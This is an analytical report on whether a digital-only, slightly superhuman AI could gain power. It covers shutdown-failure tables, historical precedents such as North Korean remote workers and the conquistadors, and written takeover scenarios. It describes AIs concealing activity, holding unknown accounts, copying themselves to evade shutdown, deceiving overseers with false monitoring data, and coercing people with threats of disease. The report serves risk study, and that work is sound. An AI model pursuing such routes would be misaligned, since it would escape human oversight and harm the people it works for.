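# How a Slightly Superhuman AI Without Robots Could Gain Power, and Why Such Case Studies Do Not Extend to Far More Capable Systems

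## The question: what can a mind without a body do?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI gains so much control over what matters to people that they can no longer reverse it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey published in February, traces worries about losing control of machines back to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Much of the argument today concerns a digital-only AI, which has no robots of its own and can act on the world only by sending and receiving data. Could such a system gain power? Power here means the ability to get the outcomes one wants against opposition, through money, people, information or machines. A route is a sequence of steps by which an AI turns access to computers into power.

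The natural objection is that an AI is a program on a computer, so people can ignore what it writes or, if that doesn't work, switch the computer off. This objection is sometimes underrated. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial" and said, "You literally unplug a cable." He thought that local measures could deal with the incidents that have happened so far.

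Ignoring the AI is the weaker half of the objection, because people already exercise most power through words, money and orders. A general who wants a bridge destroyed orders someone else to do it. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists paying, blackmailing, tricking and simply asking people as ways for an AI to get things done. It compares such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The comparison is a little generous, because a boss in prison usually built the organisation, and the fear that holds it together, before the arrest, whereas an AI would start with neither.

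Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) makes the reply more exact. Karnofsky supposes an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Such an AI could earn money through research or trading, recruit human allies, rent property in their names, and operate other people's robots and military equipment from a distance. Being digital-only therefore limits what the AI controls at the start much more than what it could control later. Karnofsky then asks the reader to picture a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming, but largely because the population is huge. The world already has millions of skilled people with internet connections, and one of them acting alone is no threat to civilisation. Lacking a body is not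 a decisive limit, then, but how much ability and how many copies an AI would need to make up for it is still an open question.

### Faster, more numerous, better

Two levels of ability matter for that question. A slightly superhuman AI is better than the best people at many kinds of mental work, but people can still follow its plans once somebody explains them. A far superhuman AI is one whose best plans people could neither invent nor recognise in advance as likely to work.

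In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways an intellect could exceed ours: speed, numbers and quality. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, illustrates them with a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes.

Bostrom's example of speed is an emulation of a human brain running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage, in which an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Bostrom writes that a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet, though a fall from table height lasts about 0.4 seconds, which would seem like a little over an hour. Waiting for people would matter more to a digital-only AI, because a reply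 that took someone one minute would seem to take about a week. Speed therefore helps most with entirely digital work, such as programming, and least with work that has to wait for a delivery or a signature.

Developing an AI system takes far more computing than running one copy of it. By the estimates in Karnofsky's essay, whoever built the first AI able to do roughly the same intellectual work as a human could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. None of these copies needs to be cleverer than a capable person. The figures rest on a forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assume that such an AI arrives around 2036. There would be fewer copies if the system needed a lot of computing for each answer,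 so the figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

More researchers may not produce more results. One commenter under *Superintelligence 5* reported that significant advances per scientist, measured from four different lists, fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed organisation, because a scientific field can only read and absorb so much. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and one of them doubted that science could shrink back to its size in the 1700s and keep up its present rate of progress. Copies of one program would find the organisational problem easier, since they could share goals and, in some designs, memories, but they would face the same shortage of easy discoveries.

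Quality is the hardest of the three to picture, because nobody has met a mind above the human range. A mind of higher quality can do things that people in practice cannot do, however long they take. Bostrom compares this to the gap between humans and other animals. Chimpanzees could not write contracts even if they thought faster or there were more of them.

Speed and numbers alone mostly give a slightly superhuman AI. A plan from a very fast mind, or from a hundred million ordinary ones, might take people years to read, but they would understand each step when they reached it. A difference in quality of thinking creates a larger gap. *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an extreme case called "strong cognitive uncontainability", in which we don't know all the rules of the domain and might not recognise the AI's solution even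 if somebody told us about it in advance. Its example is a person in the eleventh century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. That person could be as clever as anyone alive today and still lack the physics needed to see how the machine would cool a room. The entry concludes that in such a case we cannot easily put a low ceiling on how well the AI might do. This is a stronger condition than what researchers call Vingean uncertainty, the inability to predict a smarter agent's next move, which can arise with a much smaller gap.

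An AI may also not stay only slightly superhuman. Bostrom argued that any of the three forms of superintelligence could, over time, develop the technology to create the other two.

### Four outcomes that get run together

Arguments about what an AI could "do to us" often slide between four different things.

The mildest form of power is influence, where people act differently because of the AI. An AI can have influence without planning to. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which often flattered its users, many of them demanded it back. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the model had not been trying to win supporters.

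How hard such a system would be to remove is a separate question, and it bears on the other half of the objection, that people could pull the plug. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines how the United States would stop a system that had escaped its operator's control. It sets out six steps, from the most precise to the bluntest, and gives a reason why each might fail.

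| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | The AI conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Voluntary network disconnection, cancelling of credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI holds accounts that no person knows about |
| Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
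| Shutdown of the building | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and server landlords | One missed connection is enough to cause trouble, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

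They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could legally cut the power quickly. Backup power is also a practical problem, since in two recent events it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A capable system could also cause several of the failures in the table at once, by deceiving or coercing the people who would give the order, or by feeding them false monitoring data so that nobody thinks an order is necessary.

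Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a middling case, a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. They accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a plain emergency for civilisation. Engineers could also make systems easier to shut down. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could stop working unless an authorised message arrived every minute. Vermeer worried that companies may not use even a trivial switch, because they lose money and ground to competitors when they shut a system down. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* makes the same point about revenue and adds that a smart enough AI would conceal its plans until it had copies running somewhere else.

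Some AI systems would be harder to remove than others. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several properties that make removal harder, among them a gain in power too fast for anyone to react to and human dependence on the system. Dependence can protect an AI without any cunning on its part, since a hospital that cannot run without a program will not unplug it. A system can also be hard to remove but have very little power, like an old computer worm that is difficult to clear off a network.

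Takeover is the point at which people can no longer reverse an AI's control over what matters to them. The nearest official term is "loss of control", but its definitions differ. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) finds that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible, while scientists' consensus reports describe having no clear way to regain control. The paper places twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales, how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt, and divides the result into three degrees. "Deviation" is harmful but fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great sacrifice. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

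Takeover doesn't quite fit this scheme. It is permanent, like the strict degree, but people could survive it. Loss of control can also happen without takeover, because a system can be outside everyone's control without controlling much itself.

The last outcome is self-sufficiency, the ability to keep chips, power and repairs going without human help. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed it as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", reached when a population of AIs could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra thought this plausible within five to ten years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra called it a pretty late milestone and suggested weaker ones on the way, based on factors such as how many people a given population of AIs would need and whether those people would have to be experts or could just follow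 the AIs' directions.

An AI could take over while it still needs people to keep its power on, since rulers have always depended on the labour of the people they ruled. Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and only killing everyone would leave the AI with nobody to do the repairs. Self-sufficiency therefore matters more for whether an AI could survive human extinction than for whether it could give orders.

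### Could it, and would it?

Whether an AI could take power is a separate question from whether it would try. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions that are all necessary for loss of control: the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use it that way, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. The propensity might come from flawed training or from a person who instructs the system to do it. Karnofsky sets motive aside by supposing that "for some weird reason" humans keep building AIs that want to overthrow them, and then asks whether the AIs would succeed. The rest of this report also asks only what an AI could do. Showing that an AI could take over would not show that takeover is likely, but showing that it could not would make the question of motive much less urgent.

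The AI systems of December 2026 are superhuman in parts of mathematics and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they are still uneven on open-ended work, where nobody can easily check the answer. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps) reliably failed at longer tasks, but that conclusion is already out of date. A commenter on the Arbital entry complained that it wavered between extremely powerful agents and systems that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and thought people should try to design controls that work for the whole range. Today's systems are plainly of the mixed kind. They have influence, and on whether they are hard to remove, Colgan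 and colleagues report that agents have already acquired and used accounts their operators did not know about. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, classes recent findings on self-copying and resistance to shutdown as evidence about component capabilities, which falls short of showing that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

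That leaves two questions to check against the evidence. The first is whether at least one route to power works for a digital-only AI that is only slightly superhuman. One working route would be enough, so a single sound precedent or experiment counts for more than a long list of routes that fail. The second is whether a list of known routes shows the limit of what an AI could do. People wrote every such list, and a far superhuman AI is by definition one whose best plans they could not have thought of.

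## Historical cases: people who gained power without physical force

A historical example can show that a route to power works. *Superintelligence FAQ*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2016), gives two. Adolf Hitler used oratory and an understanding of people's darkest prejudices to take over a continent. Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, posted a design to a cryptography forum and became a multibillionaire. Alexander called Hitler a lower bound on how bad superintelligent persuaders could be, and Nakamoto a lower bound for superintelligent programmers with internet access.

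This is the lower-bound argument that a more capable agent could do at least as well as an ordinary person who used the same means. It is attractive because it relies on real people, such as Hitler and Nakamoto, so nobody has to guess what a cleverer mind might invent. Alexander does guess at one point, imagining a pattern of buzzes and hums that hypnotises anyone who hears it, and admits that this sounds silly. The essay is about minds as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a village idiot, but the argument also covers slightly superhuman AI, because it only requires an AI to match one gifted person at one skill.

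The argument works only if an AI could use the same means. If Hitler also needed a body, or Nakamoto needed friends, then an equally talented AI with neither might fail to gain power. We therefore look at some cases to see what else these people relied on.

### Money made at a keyboard

Nakamoto is the clearest case. As far as anyone knows, Nakamoto started with a computer, an internet connection and an unusual knowledge of cryptography. Nakamoto posted the design to a mailing list in October 2008, released the software in January 2009, and then spent about two years fixing bugs and answering questions online before disappearing. This was more work than the single post in Alexander's version. Researchers who have studied the early records usually credit Nakamoto with about a million coins, which were not worth a billion dollars until late 2013, five years after the post.

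Volunteers improved Bitcoin's code, other people opened exchanges, and speculators pushed up the price, all for their own reasons. None of them had to meet Nakamoto or know whether Nakamoto was one person or several. An AI could have done everything Nakamoto did.

Nakamoto's fortune would have been hard to use. A large sale would probably have alarmed other holders and pushed down the price. Nakamoto is not known to have spent more than a tiny fraction of the money, and an unspent fortune gives its owner no useful power. An AI also couldn't simply repeat Nakamoto's success, because Bitcoin was the first currency of its kind to catch on, and most of the thousands that imitators launched afterwards are worth little or nothing.

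Theft is easier to repeat. In February 2025 North Korean hackers took $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to international sanctions monitors cited in Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. That was about 85% of what the country stole in the first nine months of the year. The monitors counted $1.2 billion for 2024, and the US government later put the total for 2025 above $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The hackers moved the Bybit money within a day, though the preparation took longer.

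However, the thieves belonged to a state cyber force with years of practice, and their government will not arrest them. That government could also use what they stole, since the monitors found it using cryptocurrency to trade in raw materials and weapons. Stolen cryptocurrency can buy steel only if a seller accepts it as payment and someone else can take delivery. An AI has no body to arrest, but it would need a willing seller, someone to take delivery, and computers that the police could not find and seize.

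North Korean programmers working under false names are probably the closest human equivalent of a digital-only AI. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) describes thousands of state-controlled workers who take remote jobs at Western companies, often under stolen identities. According to the law firm Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026), the United Nations estimates that they earn between $250 million and $600 million a year and finds them active in over 40 countries. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker Threat*, a report by the think tank CSIS, gives a range of $350 million to $800 million as of 2024. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* gives nearly $800 million for 2024. These estimates differ enough to suggest that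 nobody has an accurate count.

The US Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a scheme that reached more than 100 US companies, used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans and brought in over $5 million across several years. That comes to about $50,000 per company, an unremarkable wage for a programmer. The total is large because it came from many workers, none of whom had to be brilliant. An AI that could run many copies of itself would also have plenty of workers.

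These workers pay other people to do what they can't do from a keyboard. According to the FBI, they pay Americans to keep company laptops running at home, appear on camera, sit through interviews, submit fingerprints and take urine tests. Only some of these helpers know what they are part of. The workers look for people who are short of money, and some teams pass whole jobs on to freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria for a fraction of the salary. This is stronger evidence than either of Alexander's examples, because employers never meet the person they are paying, and the worker hires someone else for the several parts of the job that require a physical presence.

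The scheme relies on helpers whom the police can reach, and the US Justice Department case ended with the sentencing of two Americans who had run the "laptop farms". The workers also have the support of a state. The FBI estimates that the North Korean government takes 85 to 90% of the revenue, and says that no other country has put as much national organisation into employment fraud. A lone AI would have to do the organising itself. Even with state support, the scheme has produced only income, some stolen data and some extortion, well short of control over the companies that employ the workers.

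### Followers and orders

Hitler had followers who would work for him without being hired. He had no money or reputation when he joined a tiny Munich party in 1919. He rose through speeches, organisation and a private army of several hundred thousand storm troopers, who fought his opponents in the streets. His party never won a majority in a free election, and its best result was 37%, in July 1932. President Paul von Hindenburg made him chancellor in January 1933 because conservative politicians around the president thought they could control Hitler.

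The Nazis' electoral success depended heavily on timing. Their share of the vote rose from 2.6% in May 1928 to 18.3% in September 1930, mainly because the Depression had begun rather than because Hitler had become much more persuasive.

Hitler's oratory won him about a third of the voters and a place in the negotiations, but he took over a continent only after he had a police force, tax revenue and eventually an army. *Memetic Judo #2*, a forum post about AI without bodies, rightly points out that a human dictator couldn't invade another country alone either. But the soldiers obeyed Hitler because he held an office, and he held it partly because he was a man whom other politicians could meet, bargain with and underestimate. The case therefore sets a considerably lower minimum for what a skilled persuader could achieve than Alexander suggests. It is still alarming, because a third of the voters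 in a large industrial country is a lot of influence to gain largely by talking.

If Anyone Builds It compares an AI to jailed crime bosses, who come closer to an AI's position because the state already confines them physically. Inmates founded Brazil's First Capital Command in 1993 inside a prison in Taubaté, in the state of São Paulo, so its founders did not have the head start of bosses who already ran a gang before their arrest. In May 2006 its jailed leaders used mobile phones to set off uprisings in dozens of prisons and several days of attacks on the police, in which dozens of officers died. The gang has since become one of the largest criminal organisations in South America.

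Gang members outside prison obey leaders they may never have met because they expect to go to prison sooner or later, where the gang can protect them or have them killed. An AI would lack this hold over its followers and would need a comparable one, perhaps through their wages or their secrets. The gang's leaders also needed someone to smuggle phones into the prison.

The gang is a better precedent for an AI that is hard to remove. The Brazilian authorities had identified and imprisoned its leaders, but the gang kept growing because its thousands of members could carry on without any one person. Officials who held the computer an AI originally ran on might have a similar problem if the AI had many human followers or many copies.

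### A few hundred Spaniards

The most ambitious precedents come from the sixteenth century. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) examines three men who began with a tiny share of both the soldiers and the money. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. A little over two years later, he and his allies took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of more than 200,000. Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at their first meeting and gave orders through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand men, captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513.

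These men used plenty of force, and they belong here only because they started with so little of it. Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains only part of their success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He attributes the rest to strategic and diplomatic skill, which the Europeans had learned from earlier conquests. If he is right, an AI might need only a modest edge over its opponents in technology and cunning. The fight could even look like one between two groups of humans rather than between humans and machines, with one group taking advice from AIs that turn out at the end to be in charge.

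Historians dispute who was really in charge in Mexico. In *Native conquistadors*, the archaeologist David Carballo (2021) writes that the invasion would have been impossible without native allies, above all the city-state of Tlaxcala, which supplied tens of thousands of warriors, as well as food and refuge. He calls the story of 500 Spaniards toppling an empire a "blatant falsehood". Kokotajlo doesn't quite tell that story, since his essay gives Cortés about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native allies for the final assault, which makes the Spaniards little more than 1% of the attackers.

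A stronger objection is that Cortés's allies were using him. According to a review by the historian Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra, Matthew Restall argues in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018) that Cortés was a mediocrity before and after the conquest and botched his later expeditions to Honduras and California. In this account, the Tlaxcalans chose the route to Tenochtitlan and planned the massacre at Cholula along the way, and the final siege was a war between factions of the local nobility. Dyck (2024) reviews eight recent histories in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* and calls it misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated huge empires.

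If Restall is right, cunning explains much less of what happened in Mexico. Kokotajlo's answer is that if the conquistadors had no such advantage, the conclusion is even stronger, because they won with less. That seems too hasty. Without the cunning, the remaining explanation is that they arrived when a powerful city wanted help against its enemy, and an AI can't count on that. It could look for a war to join, and there are usually a few, but it would have no guarantee of ending up in control.

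According to Carballo, a dominant city in the region normally took tribute and let its subjects run their own politics and religion, whereas Spain was starting to impose direct rule. The Tlaxcalans' bargain would have been sensible with the kind of ally they knew, but Spain was a different kind. In this respect the case supports the comparison with AI, because people who struck a deal with an AI could easily make the same mistake.

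Disease is the other standard objection, since smallpox swept through Mexico during the war and a plague had hit the Incas before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first conceded that the lesson might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. Kokotajlo also reported no change of opinion in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. However, the reading included William Prescott's nineteenth-century history, whose influence Dyck thinks historians still need to shake off. The best reply to the objection is Afonso, who had no plague or civil war to help him. But Afonso wanted only ports, the smallest prize of the three, and he had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro.

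Even the successful conquests took longer than the famous dates suggest. Kokotajlo dates complete Spanish dominance of the Inca lands to 1572, forty years after Pizarro landed. Dyck reports Restall's view that the conquest was not completed in the sixteenth century at all. Ships kept bringing more Spaniards during this time.

### The people who failed

Kokotajlo denies having cherry-picked the cases, arguing that three such conquerors from one small region in one short period can hardly be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes". Kokotajlo had never heard of Afonso before writing the essay, but predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that a third case would exist, and then found him. This was a real test of the pattern, but a modest one, because a search for conquerors finds only those who succeeded.

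Other conquistadors failed in and around Florida. Juan Ponce de León died fighting the Calusa there in 1521, Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón's settlement further north collapsed in 1526, and Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition of 1528 ended in a shipwreck, according to a history textbook from Macmillan. Hernando de Soto landed in 1539 with more than 600 men, hoping to find another Peru. He had the experience that Kokotajlo thinks mattered, because he had served under Pizarro, and he brought over three times as many soldiers as Pizarro started with. He died three years later without finding one. After more attempts failed, Philip II of Spain gave up on settling Florida for a while, according to the encyclopedia article *The Western Invasion*.

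Cortés's veterans also failed further south. Pedro de Alvarado, one of his captains, led an expedition towards the northern Inca lands in 1534. Dyck describes a disastrous crossing of the snowbound Andes, after which Alvarado discovered that a rival had already founded a Spanish town at Quito.

Failures like these easily drop out of the record. The University of West Florida's *The Settlement of Spanish Florida* carefully lists early settlements but leaves out Narváez and de Soto, whom the site covers separately, because they never founded one. Nobody keeps a list of the agitators who failed in Munich in 1919, or of the people who posted a design for a new currency and got no replies.

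The lower-bound argument can therefore set a minimum for the AI's chance of success, whereas Alexander's wording sets a minimum for the result. If *N* people try a route and *k* of them succeed, an AI that is at least as capable as they were, and has everything else they had, should have at least about a *k*/*N* chance. For example, if one would-be demagogue in a thousand succeeds, an AI with ordinary talent for demagoguery starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance. A more talented AI should do better, but how much better depends on how much of the winners' success came from skill, and we can't learn that by studying only winners.

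An AI with many copies could make up for poor odds by trying often. A thousand attempts, each with one chance in a thousand, give a 63% chance of at least one success, provided that the attempts are independent and a failure doesn't expose the others. Fraudulent job applications roughly fit this description. The FBI notes that North Korean workers go through bank accounts, addresses and social media profiles at an unusual rate because they keep getting banned, but they carry on. A failed coup is more likely to expose the plotter. Hitler went to prison after his first attempt, in 1923, but the authorities released him the following year. People who caught an AI attempting something similar would probably be less forgiving.

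| Case | Time taken | What an AI would have to replace | Outcome it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamoto | Five years to the first billion dollars | Almost nothing | Influence, if somebody spends the money |
| Bybit theft | A day, after longer preparation | A safe base, and partners who accept stolen coins | Influence |
| North Korean remote workers | Years of steady income | Paid helpers, and a state that organises and shelters the workers | Influence; some evidence of being hard to remove |
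| Hitler | Thirteen years to become chancellor | A public presence in person, and storm troopers | Influence; takeover only with a state and an army |
| First Capital Command | Thirteen years from founding to the 2006 attacks | Members outside, and a threat that they take seriously | Being hard to remove |
| Cortés | Two years for the capital, decades for the country | Spanish soldiers, native armies and later settlers | Takeover, with a great deal of force |

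The remote workers are the main reason the case for influence holds up best against the objections. Thousands of them have done the same thing, so their success can't be one person's luck. They lose little when an attempt fails, and they have shown that they can pay other people to do the parts of the job that need a body. A digital-only AI with the skills of a decent programmer could plausibly earn a living in the same way. Many copies could earn much more, although it took a state with thousands of people to earn hundreds of millions.

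There is less evidence on being hard to remove, but the Brazilian gang is a serious example, and years of arrests and sanctions have not ended the North Korean scheme either. The precedents for takeover are weak because armies decided the outcome in both Mexico and Europe, and an AI would first have to get people to supply an army. There is no precedent for self-sufficiency, since everyone in the table lived on food that other people grew.

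## Written scenarios: the routes people have worked out

No historical case shows a takeover by someone who could only send messages, so people who think an AI could manage one have had to invent the steps. Katja Grace collected some early ideas through *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* (2014), a forum post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Grace asked how an AI on an internet-connected computer could come to control substantial physical resources or manufacturing. Proposals could rely only on technology that ordinary scientists expected within fifteen years, or by 2029.

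This limit steered people away from a story of Yudkowsky's that many of them already knew. In it, an AI learns to design proteins that do whatever it wants, emails the designs to a commercial laboratory, and gets someone, through payment or deception, to mix what arrives by post. The mixture forms a crude machine that follows outside instructions and helps to build better machines. One commenter complained that people offered more evidence that a suitable laboratory existed than that an AI could solve the protein problem. That ability has since become much more plausible. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements could, and researchers now use AI to design new ones. But the story still has a weak point at a later step, because nobody has built anything like the machine.

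Grace also welcomed partial scenarios, such as the idea of taking over a self-driving car through the internet. A year later, two security researchers miles away took control of an ordinary Jeep on an American highway, with the driver's agreement, and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. An AI that could do this could cause crashes, but it's hard to see how that would lead to it owning a factory.

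### Five kinds of suggestion

The dullest suggestion, and one of the better ones, was that an AI could run a successful company. One commenter imagined that Google's founders had first built an AI, which then invented the search engine and the business model. An AI in charge of a company that size could buy robot manufacturers without explaining why, and outsiders would probably make up reasons for it. Others objected that governments restrain monopolies, and that a chief executive can negotiate a merger but can't tell the staff to make nerve gas. Another commenter objected that the US government spent more in a year than the world's ten largest companies were worth, but this is no longer true. By the end of 2025 those companies were worth at least three times annual federal spending, so a single company can now have far more economic power than people in the thread had in mind.

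Trading looked less promising. A sceptic calculated that an AI that won the entire market in high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, would make a billion or two a year, or one to two thousandths of a per cent of what the world produces. In *Superintelligence 8*, a later session of the reading group on Bostrom's book, a participant expected the world to shut the stock markets, or make people trade in person, rather than let one trader dominate them. That seems right. Ownership depends on courts to enforce it, so a rich AI would have influence long before it had anything that people couldn't take back.

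Another commenter suggested that the AI could give everyone free advice, without deceiving anyone. If the advice were good enough, people who followed it would do better than people who didn't, and would end up in charge of most things. To speed this up, the AI could refuse to help anyone who dealt with organisations that ignored it. People now ask chatbots about their work, health and marriages, so the idea seems less far-fetched than it did in 2014. But there is still no single adviser. Several companies sell competing advice and can retrain their models, and customers who trust a chatbot with a tax form don't necessarily trust it to tell them whom to obey.

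The commenters who knew most about computers tended to prefer a route in which an AI breaks into some machines, uses what it finds there to reach others, and ends up with many places to run and some control over what people can find out about it. The main objection was that breaking a system is much easier than controlling it. The Stuxnet worm reportedly ruined about a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, but its makers couldn't have used it to run the Iranian nuclear programme for their own purposes. Another objection was that few machines were powerful enough to run such an AI. One commenter guessed that it would need about ten petaflops, or ten million billion operations a second, which only a handful of supercomputers could then provide. A single server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, comes close to that at the lower precision that AI models use, so an AI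 could now find somewhere to run much more easily.

The most violent suggestions involved coercion, usually by the threat of a disease. One commenter raised what may be the best objection in the thread. The US National Security Agency has tens of thousands of skilled staff, enormous computing power, legal cover and a store of security holes, yet it surely couldn't take over Russia, so why should an AI that has to acquire all these things first do any better? Defenders replied that the agency, unlike an AI, can't multiply its staff by taking over computers, and that its staff would refuse to do most of what a takeover requires. These differences are real, but they make the AI's advantage depend on its numbers and its ruthlessness. Ruthlessness is a problem for an AI making such threats, because carrying them out could kill the people who supply its electricity.

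The remaining scenarios rely on people whom the AI hires or deceives. One commenter cited *Avogadro Corp*, a novel about an AI that can only send email. The AI gets software written and data centres built by emailing people in the names of their bosses. Others proposed that an AI could lead a movement whose members never meet it, or make a private offer to someone with gambling debts. In 2014 a commenter thought the only real obstacle to earning money online under a false identity was that clients might want to see a face and hear a voice. That obstacle has mostly gone. In 2024 criminals used faked video of senior colleagues to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong to send them about $25 million.

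Helpers and intrusion look closest to reality in 2026, because both consist mainly of things that software already does or that the North Korean remote workers have shown to be possible from a keyboard. Business and advice have come closer too, but companies still own the systems that would do the earning and advising. Coercion has changed least. (One further suggestion was that the AI would trick a group of very clever people into answering the "hypothetical" question of how an AI could take over the world.)

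### Stories about a product with an AI added

Some readers disliked such scenarios altogether. One proposed a version set in 1920, in which an AI earns money by doing arithmetic over the telephone, outcompetes every human clerk, and soon does the accounts of every large company and rules the world. Spreadsheets now do that arithmetic, and owning one has not given anyone such power. In this commenter's view, the protein story has the same structure, because its AI gains power from a future technology that nobody else in the story happens to use.

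The objection is strong for any route that depends on a particular technology. If software can design dangerous proteins, people can use it too, perhaps years before any AI wants to, and others will be building defences against it. A useful test is whether the route would still work if the AI's rivals had the same product. The arithmetic business would fail, and so would the company and the free advice unless the AI stayed well ahead for a long time. Recruiting helpers does better because it depends on people's willingness to do things for money or love, which remains even if rivals can recruit too.

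But unlike a spreadsheet, an AI agent with a goal is both the product and its user. It could decide what to do with the money, and move to another product when one stopped making money. The objection is really about how big the AI's lead is and how long it lasts, and a good scenario should specify both.

Another commenter tried to exclude gadgets with a rule. The AI could have any skill that some human has had, use it without mistakes or fatigue, and do many things at once, but it couldn't discover new laws of physics. This comes close to defining a slightly superhuman AI. Under this rule, earning money, moving it and renting computers all seemed plausible. Building a secret organisation of devoted followers was harder to judge. Many people know how to do each step, but the whole plan struck the commenter as another version of the nanotechnology story.

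### Five stories compared

Since 2014 several people have written scenarios that run from an AI's first dollar to the end of human control. In 2017 Nautilus published *The Last Invention of Man*, an extract from a book by the physicist Max Tegmark, in which a secret team called the Omegas builds an AI called Prometheus. An appendix to Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how a population of AIs could avoid shutdown. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. It has two endings, and the table uses the one in which the company keeps racing. Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes from a company called Galvanic.

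| Story | Ability assumed | First resource | How it gets physical action | When people can no longer reverse it | Where it stops being digital-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's protein story | Designs proteins to order | An email account | A laboratory and one helper | Left open, but presumably once machines build better machines | When the first machine takes instructions |
| Prometheus, in Nautilus | Worse than its makers at programming on a Friday morning, far superhuman soon after | About $1 million a day from online piecework | Employees who don't know what they work for | Some years in, when an alliance of companies outgrows governments | Never, because people build and run everything |
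| *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* | A skilled remote worker, in hundreds of millions of copies | The computers that companies run the copies on | Human allies who rent property, and robots that AIs already operate | When the AIs have a base that people hesitate to attack | When they build or seize military equipment |
| *AI 2027* | The best human coder by March 2027, better than top experts in every field by mid-2028 | Its developer's data centres | Workers who take orders through phones and special glasses, then robots | About December 2027 | During 2028, which ends with a million new robots a month |
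| Sable | Long-term memory, and reasoning that improves with more hardware | Copies of itself outside the company, and money | People it pays or deceives, then robots | After a plague it causes has made people depend on its help | When robots replace lost workers |

In every story in the table, people carry out the first physical action. None of the stories starts with an army of robots, and most of the people who help don't know what they are helping with. In all of them, an AI that is winning doesn't stay digital-only for long, and in most it has machines of its own before the end. The stories therefore describe how an AI could acquire a body, and they depend heavily on the months or years before it has one.

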